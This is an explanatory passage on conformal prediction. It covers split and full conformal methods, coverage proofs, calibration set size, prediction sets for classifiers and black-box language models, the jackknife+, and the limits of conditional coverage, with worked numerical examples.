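With the absolute error as the score, the outcomes kept in the last step form the interval ŷ(x) ± q̂.

Suppose a model's absolute errors on 19 calibration cases are, in order,

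0.3, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 3.1, 3.5, 4.0, 4.4, 5.1, 5.7, 6.2, 7.0, 7.9, 9.3, 11.6 and 15.2.

For α = 0.1, k = ⌈0.9 × 20⌉ = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 11.6. If the model predicts 50 for a new case, the 90% interval runs from 38.4 to 61.6. The same errors give intervals at other levels without retraining. The 50% interval uses the 10th smallest error and runs from 46 to 54, and the 95% interval uses the 19th and runs from 34.8 to 65.2.

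Vovk (2018), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, defines the method in an equivalent way, as a test of each candidate outcome. The p-value of y is

p(y) = (1 + the number of calibration scores that are at least s(x, y)) / (n + 1),

and the prediction set contains every y with p(y) > α. In the example, an outcome of 60 would be an error of 10. Two calibration errors are at least that large, so its p-value is 3/20 = 0.15 and it belongs to the 90% interval. An outcome of 62 would be an error of 12, which only one calibration error exceeds. Its p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, so it is left out.

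### The proof by ranks

After training, the score is a fixed function, so applying it to exchangeable cases gives exchangeable scores. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new case at its true outcome, which is unknown when the prediction is made. Every order of the n + 1 scores is equally likely, so if no two scores are equal, the rank of Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to be any integer from 1 to n + 1.

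The prediction set contains the true outcome exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂. If Sₙ₊₁ is below q̂, the k-th smallest calibration score, then at most k − 1 calibration scores are smaller than Sₙ₊₁ and its rank is at most k. If Sₙ₊₁ is above q̂, at least k calibration scores are smaller and its rank is at least k + 1. The set therefore contains the outcome exactly when the rank is one of the k lowest, which gives

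P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1).

Rounding up never lowers a number and always adds less than 1, so

1 − α ≤ P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the coverage is exactly 18/20, or 90%. With 100 it is 91/101, or 90.1%.

The formula for k uses n + 1 because the new score is ranked along with the n calibration scores. With 10 calibration scores and a 90% target, the formula sets the threshold at the 10th smallest score, which covers 10/11, or 91%, of new outcomes. Using n instead would set it at the 9th smallest, which covers 90% of the calibration scores but only 9/11, or 82%, of new outcomes. The correction matters less as n grows, and with 1,000 scores it only moves the threshold from the 900th smallest to the 901st.

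Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. If every case and outcome has the same score, for example, the prediction set contains every possible outcome. The lower bound of 1 − α therefore holds with or without ties, but the upper bound requires all the scores to be different, as absolute errors usually are when the outcome is continuous. Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020), in *Conformal Prediction*, describe a version that breaks ties at random and whose miscoverage is exactly α.

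The argument is older than conformal prediction. Counting ranks in the same way also gives the coverage of the interval from the smallest observation to the largest, and Samuel Wilks published intervals of this kind in 1941. *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction* (Hong and Nasreddine, 2026) explains that his intervals do not apply directly to regression, where each outcome comes with its own inputs. Split conformal prediction instead applies them to the model's errors on held-out cases, then converts the result into an interval for the outcome.

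The proof requires the score to be fixed before anyone uses the calibration outcomes. Training cases cannot serve for calibration in this simple way, because a model usually fits them more closely than it will fit new ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which someone picks whichever of two trained models has the smaller error on the calibration set. This choice depends on the calibration outcomes, so the guarantee no longer holds. The training data need not resemble the new cases, as long as the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable given the training data. An interval can lose its coverage if the new cases come from a different population than the calibration cases.

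### What the model and the score contribute

The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy. A poor model makes larger errors on the calibration set, which raises the threshold and widens the interval. Suppose outcomes are normal with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the calibration set is large. For a model that always predicts 50, the threshold is about 16.4 and the 90% interval runs from 33.6 to 66.4. For a model that always predicts 70, the threshold is about 32.8 and the interval runs from 37.2 to 102.8. Both intervals cover 90% of outcomes, but the second is twice as wide.

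Even a useless score gives valid sets. Angelopoulos and Bates consider a score that is random noise. With ten possible labels and a 90% target, each label, right or wrong, then has about a 90% chance of entering the set. The set meets the coverage target, but it includes about nine labels on average, so it gives the user almost no information. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method.

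The proof also holds for any shape of distribution. In the earlier example of a right-skewed outcome with a mean of 50, the normal model's 99% interval missed 2.8% of outcomes. In a large sample, conformal calibration around a prediction of 50 gives a 99% interval of about 13.9 to 86.1, which misses 1% of outcomes.

That interval, 37.0 to 63.0, fits the skewed outcome poorly, since no outcome is below 40 and all the misses lie above the upper end. This happens because the absolute error treats errors in both directions alike. One remedy is to calibrate each side separately, using the errors y − ŷ(x) for the upper endpoint and ŷ(x) − y for the lower one, each with a miscoverage level of α/2. By the same rank argument, each endpoint then has a miss rate of at most α/2. The 90% interval becomes about 40.5 to 70.0, which are the true 5% and 95% quantiles. It is wider than before (29.5 against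 26.1), but its misses are split equally between the two sides.

Both versions give every case an interval of the same width. Other scores let the width vary with the inputs, which helps when some cases are noisier than others. With any score, coverage is guaranteed only on average over all cases.

### The smallest calibration set

The guarantee holds for any n, but for a very small n the interval is the whole number line. With 8 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k = ⌈0.9 × 9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth score, so the method sets the threshold to infinity. The largest of the 8 errors would be too small a threshold, because a new error stays below it with probability 8/9, or 88.9%. With 9 cases, k is also 9, the threshold is the largest error, and the coverage is exactly 90%.

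In general, a finite interval requires

n ≥ (1 − α)/α.

A 95% interval therefore needs at least 19 calibration cases, a 99% interval needs 99 and a 99.9% interval needs 999. Calibrating the two sides separately roughly doubles these numbers, so even a 90% interval then needs 19. Fisher's formula needs far fewer cases because it assumes the tail has the shape of a normal distribution.

With the minimum number of cases, the largest error alone determines the interval's width. In the example with 19 errors, one bad prediction gives the 95% interval a half-width of 15.2. Without that case, the largest remaining error would be 11.6, but 18 cases would be too few for a finite 95% interval.

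### Coverage with one particular calibration set

The 90% coverage is also an average over the calibration sets that might have been drawn. In practice, people usually draw one calibration set, compute the threshold once and use it for every later prediction. If the calibration cases happen to be unusually easy to predict, the threshold is too low and the later predictions have lower coverage than intended.

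The size of this effect can be worked out exactly when the cases are independent and the scores continuous. Let F(q) be the probability that a new score is at most q. With a fixed threshold, the coverage is F(q̂). The values F(S₁), …, F(Sₙ) are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores, and F(q̂) is the k-th smallest of them. The k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers has a known distribution, called Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with

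mean k/(n + 1) and variance k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

For a 90% target, this gives:

| Calibration cases | Threshold | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | 18th smallest | 0.900 | 0.065 | 20% |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 0.901 | 0.030 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 0.900 | 0.009 | under 0.01% |

With 19 calibration cases, coverage averages exactly 90% over all calibration sets, but it falls below 85% for one set in five. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, since coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%. The standard deviation of coverage shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many cases.

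Aiming for a higher coverage protects against an unlucky draw of the calibration set, and Vovk proved how much higher it has to be. With 1,000 calibration cases, using the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st gives coverage of at least 90% for about 95% of calibration sets. His simpler formula lowers α by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the accepted chance of a bad draw. This lowers α more than necessary, and for δ = 0.05 it leads to the 940th smallest score.

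These results assume that the cases are independent, whereas the average guarantee assumes only that they are exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that exchangeable scores can depend on one another, so the calibration scores may all be unusually low. In that case, drawing more scores may not bring coverage closer to 90%.

### Sets of labels

The same five steps work when the outcome is a category. Most classifiers estimate a probability for each label, and one simple score for label y is one minus its estimated probability, so unlikely labels get high scores.

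Suppose a classifier identifies leaves as oak, beech, elm or birch, and the 18th smallest of 19 calibration scores is 0.72. The 90% prediction set then contains every label with a probability of at least 0.28. For a leaf with probabilities of 0.55 for oak, 0.30 for beech, 0.10 for elm and 0.05 for birch, the set is oak and beech. The guarantee holds even if the classifier's probabilities are badly overconfident, because the threshold is calculated from the scores of the true labels in the calibration data.

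According to Angelopoulos and Bates, this score gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover easy cases too often and hard ones too rarely. If the classifier gives the four trees similar probabilities, such as 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23, no label reaches 0.28, so the set is empty and can't contain the true label.

Adaptive prediction sets, which Romano, Sesia and Candès proposed in 2020, reduce this problem by using cumulative probabilities. If the probabilities were exactly right, one could add labels from the most likely downwards and stop once their total reached 90%. Since they are usually not, the stopping point comes from the calibration set. The score of a label is its own probability plus those of all the more likely labels. For the leaf with probabilities 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the scores are 0.55 for oak, 0.85 for beech, 0.95 for elm and 1 for birch. The threshold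 is again the k-th smallest calibration score, and the set adds labels in order until their total reaches it. With a threshold of 0.94, the two methods compare as follows:

| Oak | Beech | Elm | Birch | One minus probability | Adaptive set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | oak | oak |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | oak, beech | oak, beech, elm |
| 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | empty | all four |

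The adaptive set includes the label that takes the total past the threshold, so it is never empty. For the first leaf, oak alone has a score of 0.97, so a strict rule that kept only labels with scores up to 0.94 would have produced an empty set. Including the label that crosses the threshold cannot lower coverage, but it makes the sets larger, as the second leaf shows.

The p-values of the labels are informative even without a chosen α. *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility* (Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk, 1999) introduced two summaries of them. Confidence is the highest coverage level at which the set contains a single label, which is one minus the second-largest p-value. Credibility is the largest p-value. If the p-values for a leaf are 0.30 for oak, 0.15 for beech and 0.05 for each of the other two labels, the prediction is oak, with a confidence of 85% and a credibility of 0.30.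 A very low credibility means that even the best label fits worse than nearly all the calibration cases, which may be because the leaf comes from a species other than these four.

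## What does it mean that conformal prediction is applied after training?

Split conformal prediction is a post hoc adjustment, meaning that it is applied after training and leaves the base model unchanged. Anyone who can run the model on fresh labelled cases can calculate the threshold from the model's outputs and the true outcomes, for example by using the absolute errors as scores. Calibration does not need the model's weights, its gradients (the derivatives that guide training), its training data or any assumption about the noise.

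Most of the Bayesian and ensemble methods described earlier change how the network is trained or require several networks. Monte Carlo dropout works on a finished network only if its developers trained it with dropout.

The Laplace approximation is an exception because it is applied after training. It fits a normal distribution around the trained network's weights, using the curvature of the loss at those weights. However, it requires access to the weights and gradients, assumes normal noise and has no coverage guarantee. In *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025) tested it with a 90% coverage target. Its intervals covered 85.4% of outcomes on a protein data set and 97.5% on a Facebook data set, where they were four times as wide as those of split conformal prediction.

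### A language model behind an API

Many users can reach a language model only through a company's API. Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) uses these to calculate conformal scores for closed GPT models on medical multiple-choice questions. If the API returns only text, users can ask the same question many times and count the answers. Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, compared the two approaches on six open-weight models, where both are possible. They sampled 20 answers from each model for every question they used from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. Uncertainty based on the counts separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than uncertainty based on the probabilities (0.673 against 0.661, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

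*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) applied the counting approach to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Mouzouni asked the model each question ten times and ranked the distinct answers by frequency. The nonconformity score is the rank of the correct answer, so a threshold of 2 means keeping the two most frequent answers. He used 500 questions for calibration and 500 for testing, with a 90% coverage target.

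On grade-school mathematics problems the threshold was 1, so each set held only the most frequent answer, which was right 95.6% of the time. Coverage exceeded the target because ranks are whole numbers and most scores were tied at 1. On MMLU the threshold was 2 and the sets held 1.11 answers on average, but they contained the right answer for only 83.8% of questions.

This does not contradict the theorem. A set of sampled answers cannot contain an answer the model never gave, and on 15.2% of the MMLU questions the right option did not appear in any of 20 samples. Mouzouni therefore adds a flag, meaning "none of these", after the last sampled answer in each ranking. If the right answer never appeared, its score is the rank of the flag. The guarantee then covers how often a set contains the right answer or, if the model never gave it, the flag. The sets did so on 98.0% of the questions.

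However, the flag is not very informative. When all ten samples agree, the flag ranks second, so a threshold of 2 always includes it. It appeared in 88.6% of the MMLU sets, including many where the unanimous answer was right. Allowing unsampled options into the sets would not help much, because they all tie for last place when frequency is the score, and at a 90% target every set would have to contain all four options.

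The samples for all five of Mouzouni's benchmarks cost at most $84, but the user also needs ten samples for each later question that requires a prediction set. The threshold applies only to the model and settings used in calibration, so the user has to calibrate again if the company updates the model.

### An expensive simulation

Engineers can calculate the air resistance of a car design by simulating the airflow, but this is slow. A surrogate is a model trained to imitate the simulation much faster. In *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates*, Jia, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate to predict the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the drag coefficient from a car's shape. They used 400 simulated cars for training and calibration and another 50 for testing.

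They trained on 320 cars and calibrated on the other 80, rotating the split to get five models. Before calibration, the intervals covered 82.4% of the test cars on average. Calibration lowered the lower endpoints by one constant and raised the upper endpoints by another, which increased coverage to 88.4% and the average width from 0.0187 to 0.0212. With only 50 test cars, the measured coverage of a method that is right 90% of the time typically varies by about four percentage points, so 88.4% is consistent with the 90% target.

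The calibration step used saved predictions and required no new simulations. Jia and colleagues recommend giving priority for a full simulation to cars whose intervals contain the design target for drag, because the surrogate's predictions are not precise enough to show whether those designs meet it.

### What calibration cannot repair

The threshold is a single number, so changing it can't enlarge the prediction sets for hard cases while shrinking those for easy ones. Calibration can therefore correct an error that all cases share. Suppose a model estimates the standard deviation of normal noise at half its true value everywhere, and the score is the error divided by this estimate. For a 90% target, the threshold is about 3.29 instead of 1.645, and the intervals have the right width.

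It cannot correct a score that mistakes easy cases for hard ones. Take the earlier example, where the noise has a standard deviation of 5 in the quiet half of the cases and 15 in the noisy half. With a large calibration set and the same score, the 90% intervals depend on the model's estimates of the spread as follows:

| Estimated spread | Quiet half | Noisy half | Average half-width | Coverage in the noisy half |
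| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | ±8.2 | ±24.7 | 16.4 | 90% |
| The same for all cases | ±19.2 | ±19.2 | 19.2 | 80% |
| The two halves swapped | ±57.7 | ±19.2 | 38.4 | 80% |

Overall coverage is 90% in every row. In the last row, the intervals for quiet cases are three times as wide as those for noisy cases, whatever the threshold. Information about which cases are hard has to come from the model or the score. When Jia and colleagues predicted the pressure at each point on a car's surface, they also trained the network to estimate the size of its error. Scaling the intervals by this estimate made them 9% narrower than constant-width intervals, with coverage of about 90% for both.

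Calibration also cannot make up for a weak model. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two small open-weight language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B. Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. On English questions with four options, Qwen answered 56% correctly and Jais 37%. At a 90% target, Qwen's sets held 2.51 options on average and Jais's held 3.44. Randomly chosen sets would need an average of 3.6 options to reach the same coverage. More than half of Jais's sets were uninformative because they contained all four options.

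Both models were also badly overconfident. Qwen gave more than 99% probability to its answer on 69% of the English questions, and about a third of those answers were wrong. Mariya rescaled the probabilities with a single constant, which removed most of the overconfidence but left the average size of Qwen's sets at 2.51. Smaller sets would require a model that answers more questions correctly, or at least one whose probabilities better separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

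### The cost of holding data out

Cases used for calibration can't be used for training, which can make the model less accurate. In the drag study, the average error was 0.0054 for models trained on 320 cars and 0.0050 for a model trained on all 400. Tailor and colleagues found a larger effect in a network that draws boxes around the faces of cats and dogs. Setting aside a quarter of the training images raised its localisation error from 20.1% to 27.5%. For a closed language model, which the user could not have trained anyway, the main drawback is having to label the calibration questions.

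When data are scarce, the calibration set is small too. *Inductive Conformal Prediction under Data Scarcity* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2024) used data sets of 100 to 1,000 cases and set aside a fifth of the training data for calibration. Average coverage over 100 repetitions met or came close to the target in every experiment. In one example with a 90% target, average coverage stabilized at about 800 cases, 160 of them for calibration. A 99% interval needs at least 99 calibration cases, or about 500 cases in total at this ratio. More data did not always make the intervals narrower, and none of the three scores compared was consistently the best.

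Intervals from small calibration sets also vary more in width. Jia and colleagues repeated the drag calibration 500 times at each of several set sizes. With 40 calibration cars, the average width was 0.0347, with a standard deviation of 0.0048 across repetitions. With 200 cars, these figures fell to 0.0317 and 0.0019.

Even 500 cases can leave the threshold unstable if the scores are whole numbers. Mouzouni randomly split the mathematics problems 100 times for GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model whose most frequent answer was right about 90% of the time. Of the 100 splits, 82 gave a threshold of 1 and 18 gave a threshold of 2.

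### Why the training errors are too small

The model is calibrated on cases held out of training, although using all the data for both steps would be simpler. Training adjusts the model to fit the training cases and not the new one, so their scores are not exchangeable with the new score, which tends to be larger.

In ordinary linear regression, the problem grows with the size of the model. Suppose the inputs and the noise are normal, and the model has p coefficients and n training cases, both large. The standard deviation of the training errors is then about (1 − p/n) times that of the errors on new cases. A 90% interval calibrated on the training errors covers about 86% of new outcomes when there are ten training cases per coefficient, and about 59% when there are two.

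Suppose the outcomes are 2, 4, 6 and 8, there are no inputs, and the model always predicts their mean, 5. The training errors are 3, 1, 1 and 3. For an 80% interval, the threshold is the fourth smallest error, 3, since ⌈0.8 × 5⌉ = 4, so the interval runs from 2 to 8. This is too narrow because each of the four outcomes moved the mean closer to itself, while the new outcome had no effect on it.

### Full conformal prediction

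Full conformal prediction uses every case for both training and calibration. It restores the symmetry by including the new case in the training data. Since its outcome is unknown, one has to try each possible value:

1. Choose a candidate outcome y for the new case.
2. Add the new case with this outcome to the n training cases, and fit the model to all n + 1.
3. Calculate the model's errors on all n + 1 cases.
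4. Keep y if the new case's error is among the k smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉.
5. Repeat for every other candidate.

If the training procedure does not depend on the order of the cases, then when y is the true outcome, training treats all n + 1 cases alike. Their errors are therefore exchangeable, so the argument about ranks applies and coverage is at least 1 − α.

In the example with 2, 4, 6 and 8, k is again 4, so a candidate is left out of the interval only if its error is the largest of the five. If y = 9, the mean of the five values is 5.8. The new case's error is 3.2, smaller than the error of 3.8 for the outcome 2, so 9 is in the interval. If y = 12, the mean is 6.4 and the new case has the largest error, 5.6, so 12 is left out. The full interval runs from 0 to 10, compared with 2 to 8 for the invalid method.

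Refitting a neural network takes far more computation than refitting a mean. With a grid of 100 candidates and 1,000 new cases, the procedure trains the network 100,000 times. Some simpler models have an exact shortcut. In ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, each error before taking absolute values is a linear function of y. The ranks can therefore change only where two errors are equal in size, and a single fit is enough to find all these points. The same method gives the upper endpoint in the example. For candidates above 5, the new case's error is 0.8y − 4 and the error for the outcome 2 is 0.2y + 2, and these are equal at y = 10.

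### The jackknife+

The jackknife+, which Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani published in 2021, avoids trying candidate outcomes. It uses all the data, but measures the error on each case with a model trained without that case.

1. For each training case i, fit the model to the other n − 1 cases and record its absolute error Rᵢ on case i.
2. Use each of these n models to predict the new outcome, giving μᵢ.
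3. Calculate μᵢ − Rᵢ and μᵢ + Rᵢ for every i.
4. The lower endpoint is the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest value of μᵢ − Rᵢ, where the brackets mean rounding down. The upper endpoint is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest value of μᵢ + Rᵢ.

For the same four outcomes:

| Outcome left out | Mean of the others (μᵢ) | Error (Rᵢ) | μᵢ − Rᵢ | μᵢ + Rᵢ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 1.33 | 4 | 6.67 |
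| 6 | 4.67 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

With α = 0.2, the interval is again 0 to 10, from the smallest value in the fourth column to the largest in the fifth.

The jackknife+ has a weaker guarantee, though. If the cases are exchangeable, its coverage is at least 1 − 2α, so an interval with a 90% target is guaranteed only to have at least 80% coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain the factor of two with a tournament. Suppose there are 19 training cases and one new case, and each pair plays a game. For each game, we fit the model to the other 18 cases, and the case with the larger error wins. If a 90% interval misses the new outcome, the new case must have won at least 18 of its 19 games.

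If every game used the same fixed model, as in split conformal prediction, the cases would follow a single ranking and only the top two could win at least 18 games. The new case is equally likely to be any of the 20, so the chance of a miss would be at most 2/20, or 10%. In the jackknife+, each game uses a different model. Three cases could then beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, and also beat everyone else, so all three would win 18 games. No more than three cases can do this, so the chance of a miss is at most 15%. As the number of cases grows, this maximum approaches 20%. Such circles are rare if leaving out a case or two barely changes the model, and coverage is then usually close to 1 − α.

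The jackknife+ fits n models once and reuses them for every new case. A variant, CV+, leaves out a group of cases at a time, so ten groups need only ten fits. Jia and colleagues used a related method for drag. They pooled the calibration scores of their five models, so that each of the 400 cars had a score from a model trained without it, and then trained a sixth model on all 400 cars. Calibration raised the sixth model's coverage from 84% to 94% and its average interval width from 0.0181 to 0.0227. Because the sixth model produced none of the scores, neither the split conformal guarantee nor the CV+ guarantee applies directly.

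All these methods require the training data and the ability to retrain the model, so they are not post hoc. Someone who can only query a closed language model cannot use them. For the drag surrogate, the jackknife+ would require training 400 networks.

### Approximating the refits

Tailor and colleagues train a neural network once and estimate how its errors would change if the new case were added with outcome y. Near the trained weights, they treat the network as linear, which allows them to use the shortcut for ridge regression. If f is the trained network and x the new case's inputs, the estimated errors, before taking absolute values, are

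new case: (y − f(x)) / (1 + h)

training case i: yᵢ − f(xᵢ) − hᵢ(y − f(x)) / (1 + h).

Here h measures how strongly the new case would move the network's prediction at x towards y, and hᵢ measures how strongly it would affect the prediction for case i. Both come from the network's gradients. For the mean of four outcomes, h and every hᵢ equal 1/4, and the formulas give exactly the errors in the earlier example. The formulas are only approximate for a neural network, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds.

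Tailor and colleagues compared the approximation with split conformal prediction, for which they set aside half of the training data. With a 90% target, the results on four of their data sets were:

| Data set | Cases | Width, approximation | Width, split | Coverage, approximation | Coverage, split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yacht | 308 | 1.59 | 2.55 | 87.4% | 89.6% |
| Boston | 506 | 9.18 | 10.64 | 90.6% | 89.6% |
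| Protein | 45,730 | 10.24 | 13.04 | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| Facebook | 81,311 | 18.40 | 16.39 | 90.5% | 90.0% |

On the Boston data, the approximation gave narrower intervals without losing coverage. On the protein data, the intervals were narrower partly because they covered too few outcomes, and on the Facebook data they were wider than those of the split method. Tailor and colleagues also describe a variant with guaranteed coverage, but it again requires a separate calibration set.

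The approximation avoids retraining, but it still needs the weights, the gradients and the training data. It also inverts a matrix with one row per parameter, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. This was feasible for the networks in these tests, which had 50 units per layer, but larger networks need further approximations.

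## Why does the guarantee hold on average and not for each case?

The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction is an average over all the cases that might come next, so the intervals can miss far more often for some kinds of cases than for others. For example, suppose a model always predicts the correct mean, and the noise around it is normal with a standard deviation of 1 for four fifths of cases and 3 for the rest. With the absolute error as the score and a large calibration set, every case gets a 90% interval of ±2.37 around its prediction. That interval covers 98.2% of outcomes in the low-noise group but only 57.0% in the high-noise group. Average coverage is 90%, but 86% of the misses are in the high-noise group.

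Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, worked out how uneven the coverage can be. If marginal coverage is at least 1 − α, then for any δ between 0 and 1, at least a share 1 − δ of cases have a conditional coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. Otherwise, more than a share δ of cases would have a miss rate above α/δ, which alone would push the average miss rate above α. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, at least 80% of cases have a coverage of 50% or more, so the example is not far from the worst possible. With δ = 0.1 the bound is zero, so a tenth of cases could have no coverage at all. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, give the example of a disease that is easy to diagnose in 90% of patients. Prediction sets that were right for all those patients and wrong for everyone else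 would still have 90% coverage.

Colombo also proved a sharper bound that uses the variance of the conditional coverage across cases. In the two-group example, it raises the bound from 50% to 57%, the true figure. In practice this variance is hard to estimate. Colombo estimates it by averaging coverage over each case's nearest neighbours, about five in his two regression data sets. With five neighbours and a true coverage of 95% everywhere, chance alone would give an estimated variance of about 0.0095. His estimates for four conformal methods on those data sets were between 0.007 and 0.015, too close to that figure to show which method covered most evenly.

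### The impossibility theorem

When the inputs are continuous, no useful method can guarantee coverage of at least 1 − α, such as 90%, at every input value for every data distribution. Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved this in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, and Vovk proved a version that also applies to labels. For numerical outcomes, a method with this guarantee would have to return a set of infinite length with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input value, even for very simple distributions, so the expected length would be infinite. For labels, it would have to include each possible label with probability at least 1 − α, so its sets would be no better than those built from random scores.

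The proof changes the distribution in a part of the input space so small that a sample will probably contain no cases from it. For example, a method might usually return intervals of width 10 in some region of the inputs. If a small part of that region has a probability of one in a million, a sample of 1,000 cases has a 99.9% chance of containing none from that part. Suppose the proof changes the distribution only there, so that outcomes are spread evenly between minus one million and one million. The method almost always receives the same data as before, so it still usually returns intervals of width 10. Each of those intervals now covers 0.0005% of the outcomes in the small part.

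The method must also have conditional coverage for the altered distribution. It therefore has to return enormous intervals in the region most of the time, even when the data come from the original distribution, because it cannot distinguish the two distributions. No finite width is enough, since the altered outcomes could be spread over any range. A method can meet the requirement by randomly returning the whole number line 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise. This gives 90% coverage at every x, but the sets contain no information about the outcome.

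The theorem does not apply to an input value that has a positive probability, such as a blood group. Calibration cases with exactly that value will turn up, so one can calibrate on them alone. The theorem also allows methods whose conditional coverage approaches the target as the sample grows, if the distribution of outcomes changes gradually with x. Lei and Wasserman constructed one that keeps its marginal guarantee at every sample size.

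### Coverage in every large subgroup

A compromise is to require coverage only in sufficiently large subgroups. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) asked for coverage of at least 1 − α in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Raising the marginal coverage to 1 − αδ is a crude way to achieve this. Even if every miss fell in one subgroup of size δ, that subgroup's miss rate would be αδ/δ = α. For a 95% target and subgroups of at least 10% of the population, everyone would get a 99.5% interval.

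Barber and colleagues proved that, when the inputs are continuous, no method can do essentially better. In the two-group example, covering 90% of cases in every subgroup that makes up at least 20% of the population means using 98% intervals, which are ±4.93 if the width is constant. Even if we knew the whole distribution and could vary the width from case to case, 98% coverage would need an average of about ±3.2, compared with ±2.3 for 90% coverage in each of the two groups.

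The proof builds a subgroup from the cases whose outcomes are the most extreme for their inputs. It starts with a very long but finite list of possible cases. With continuous inputs, no two cases share the same values, so the inputs alone identify the extreme cases and form a subgroup like any other. A method that has only a small sample cannot detect whether the sample came from the list or from the original distribution. It therefore has to cover 90% of the extreme outcomes as well, which makes the intervals very wide.

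Useful intervals become possible if one limits the subgroups in advance, for example to patients whose inputs lie within some distance of a given patient's. Whether this works depends on the complexity of the collection of subgroups, which Barber and colleagues measure by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the subgroups can divide in every possible way. Balls in a space of d inputs have VC dimension d + 1. If the VC dimension is far below δn/log² n, a modified split conformal method has the required coverage and, in simple models, nearly the best possible width. For each new case, the method uses the largest threshold among all the subgroups that contain the case, which may be infeasible to compute when there are many subgroups.

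### Separate calibration for each group

If the groups are few and do not overlap, one can run split conformal prediction separately in each, a method often called Mondrian conformal prediction. The rank argument applies within every group, so each has coverage of at least 1 − α. In the two-group example, the intervals become ±1.64 for quiet cases and ±4.93 for noisy ones, and the average half-width falls from 2.37 to 2.30.

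Vovk tested the idea on 4,601 emails, using 999 of them for calibration and a target error rate of 5%. Averaged over eight random splits, prediction sets built with one threshold for both labels left out the true label for 3.6% of legitimate emails and 9.1% of spam. The groups here are the labels, which are unknown at prediction time, so Vovk compared each candidate label's score only with the scores of calibration emails that had that label. The error rates became 5.1% for legitimate emails and 5.2% for spam, while the share of emails whose set contained both labels rose from 0.4% to 1.2%.

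Guaranteeing coverage within each group takes more data, because every group needs its own calibration set, and Vovk advises against groups of fewer than about 100 cases. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide a population into 1,024 groups, which would require over 100,000 labelled cases at 100 per group. Coverage within each group is still only an average, so if a group mixes easy and hard cases, the intervals can cover the easy ones too often and the hard ones too rarely. Lei and Wasserman's method divides the input space into cells that shrink as the data grow, but ten inputs with five ranges each already produce almost ten million cells.

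### Overlapping groups and reweighted populations

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, start from a different way of writing conditional coverage. A prediction set has coverage of exactly 1 − α at almost every x if and only if

E[f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0

for every function f, where 1{…} is 1 if the set contains the outcome and 0 if not. With f = 1 this is marginal coverage. If f is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, it is coverage within the group. More generally, a non-negative f describes a reweighted population, in which cases with inputs x are f(x) times as common as before. Demanding the equation for every f is impossible, so Gibbs and colleagues demand it for a chosen class, such as all weighted sums of d given functions.

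Their method replaces the single threshold with a threshold function g(x) from the same class. As in full conformal prediction, it tries every candidate outcome y for the new case, but it refits only g, not the base model. For each candidate, it fits g to all n + 1 scores by quantile regression at level 1 − α and keeps y if its score is at most the value of g at the new case's inputs.

If g may only be a constant, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. The proof for a larger class uses the slope of the pinball loss. At the best fit, changing g slightly in the direction of any f in the class cannot reduce the total loss. Apart from scores that lie exactly on g, this means that

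Σ f(Xᵢ) · (1{Sᵢ ≤ g(Xᵢ)} − (1 − α)) = 0,

where the sum includes the new case. When y is the true outcome, the fit treats all n + 1 cases alike, so the new case's term has the same expected value as every other term, namely zero.

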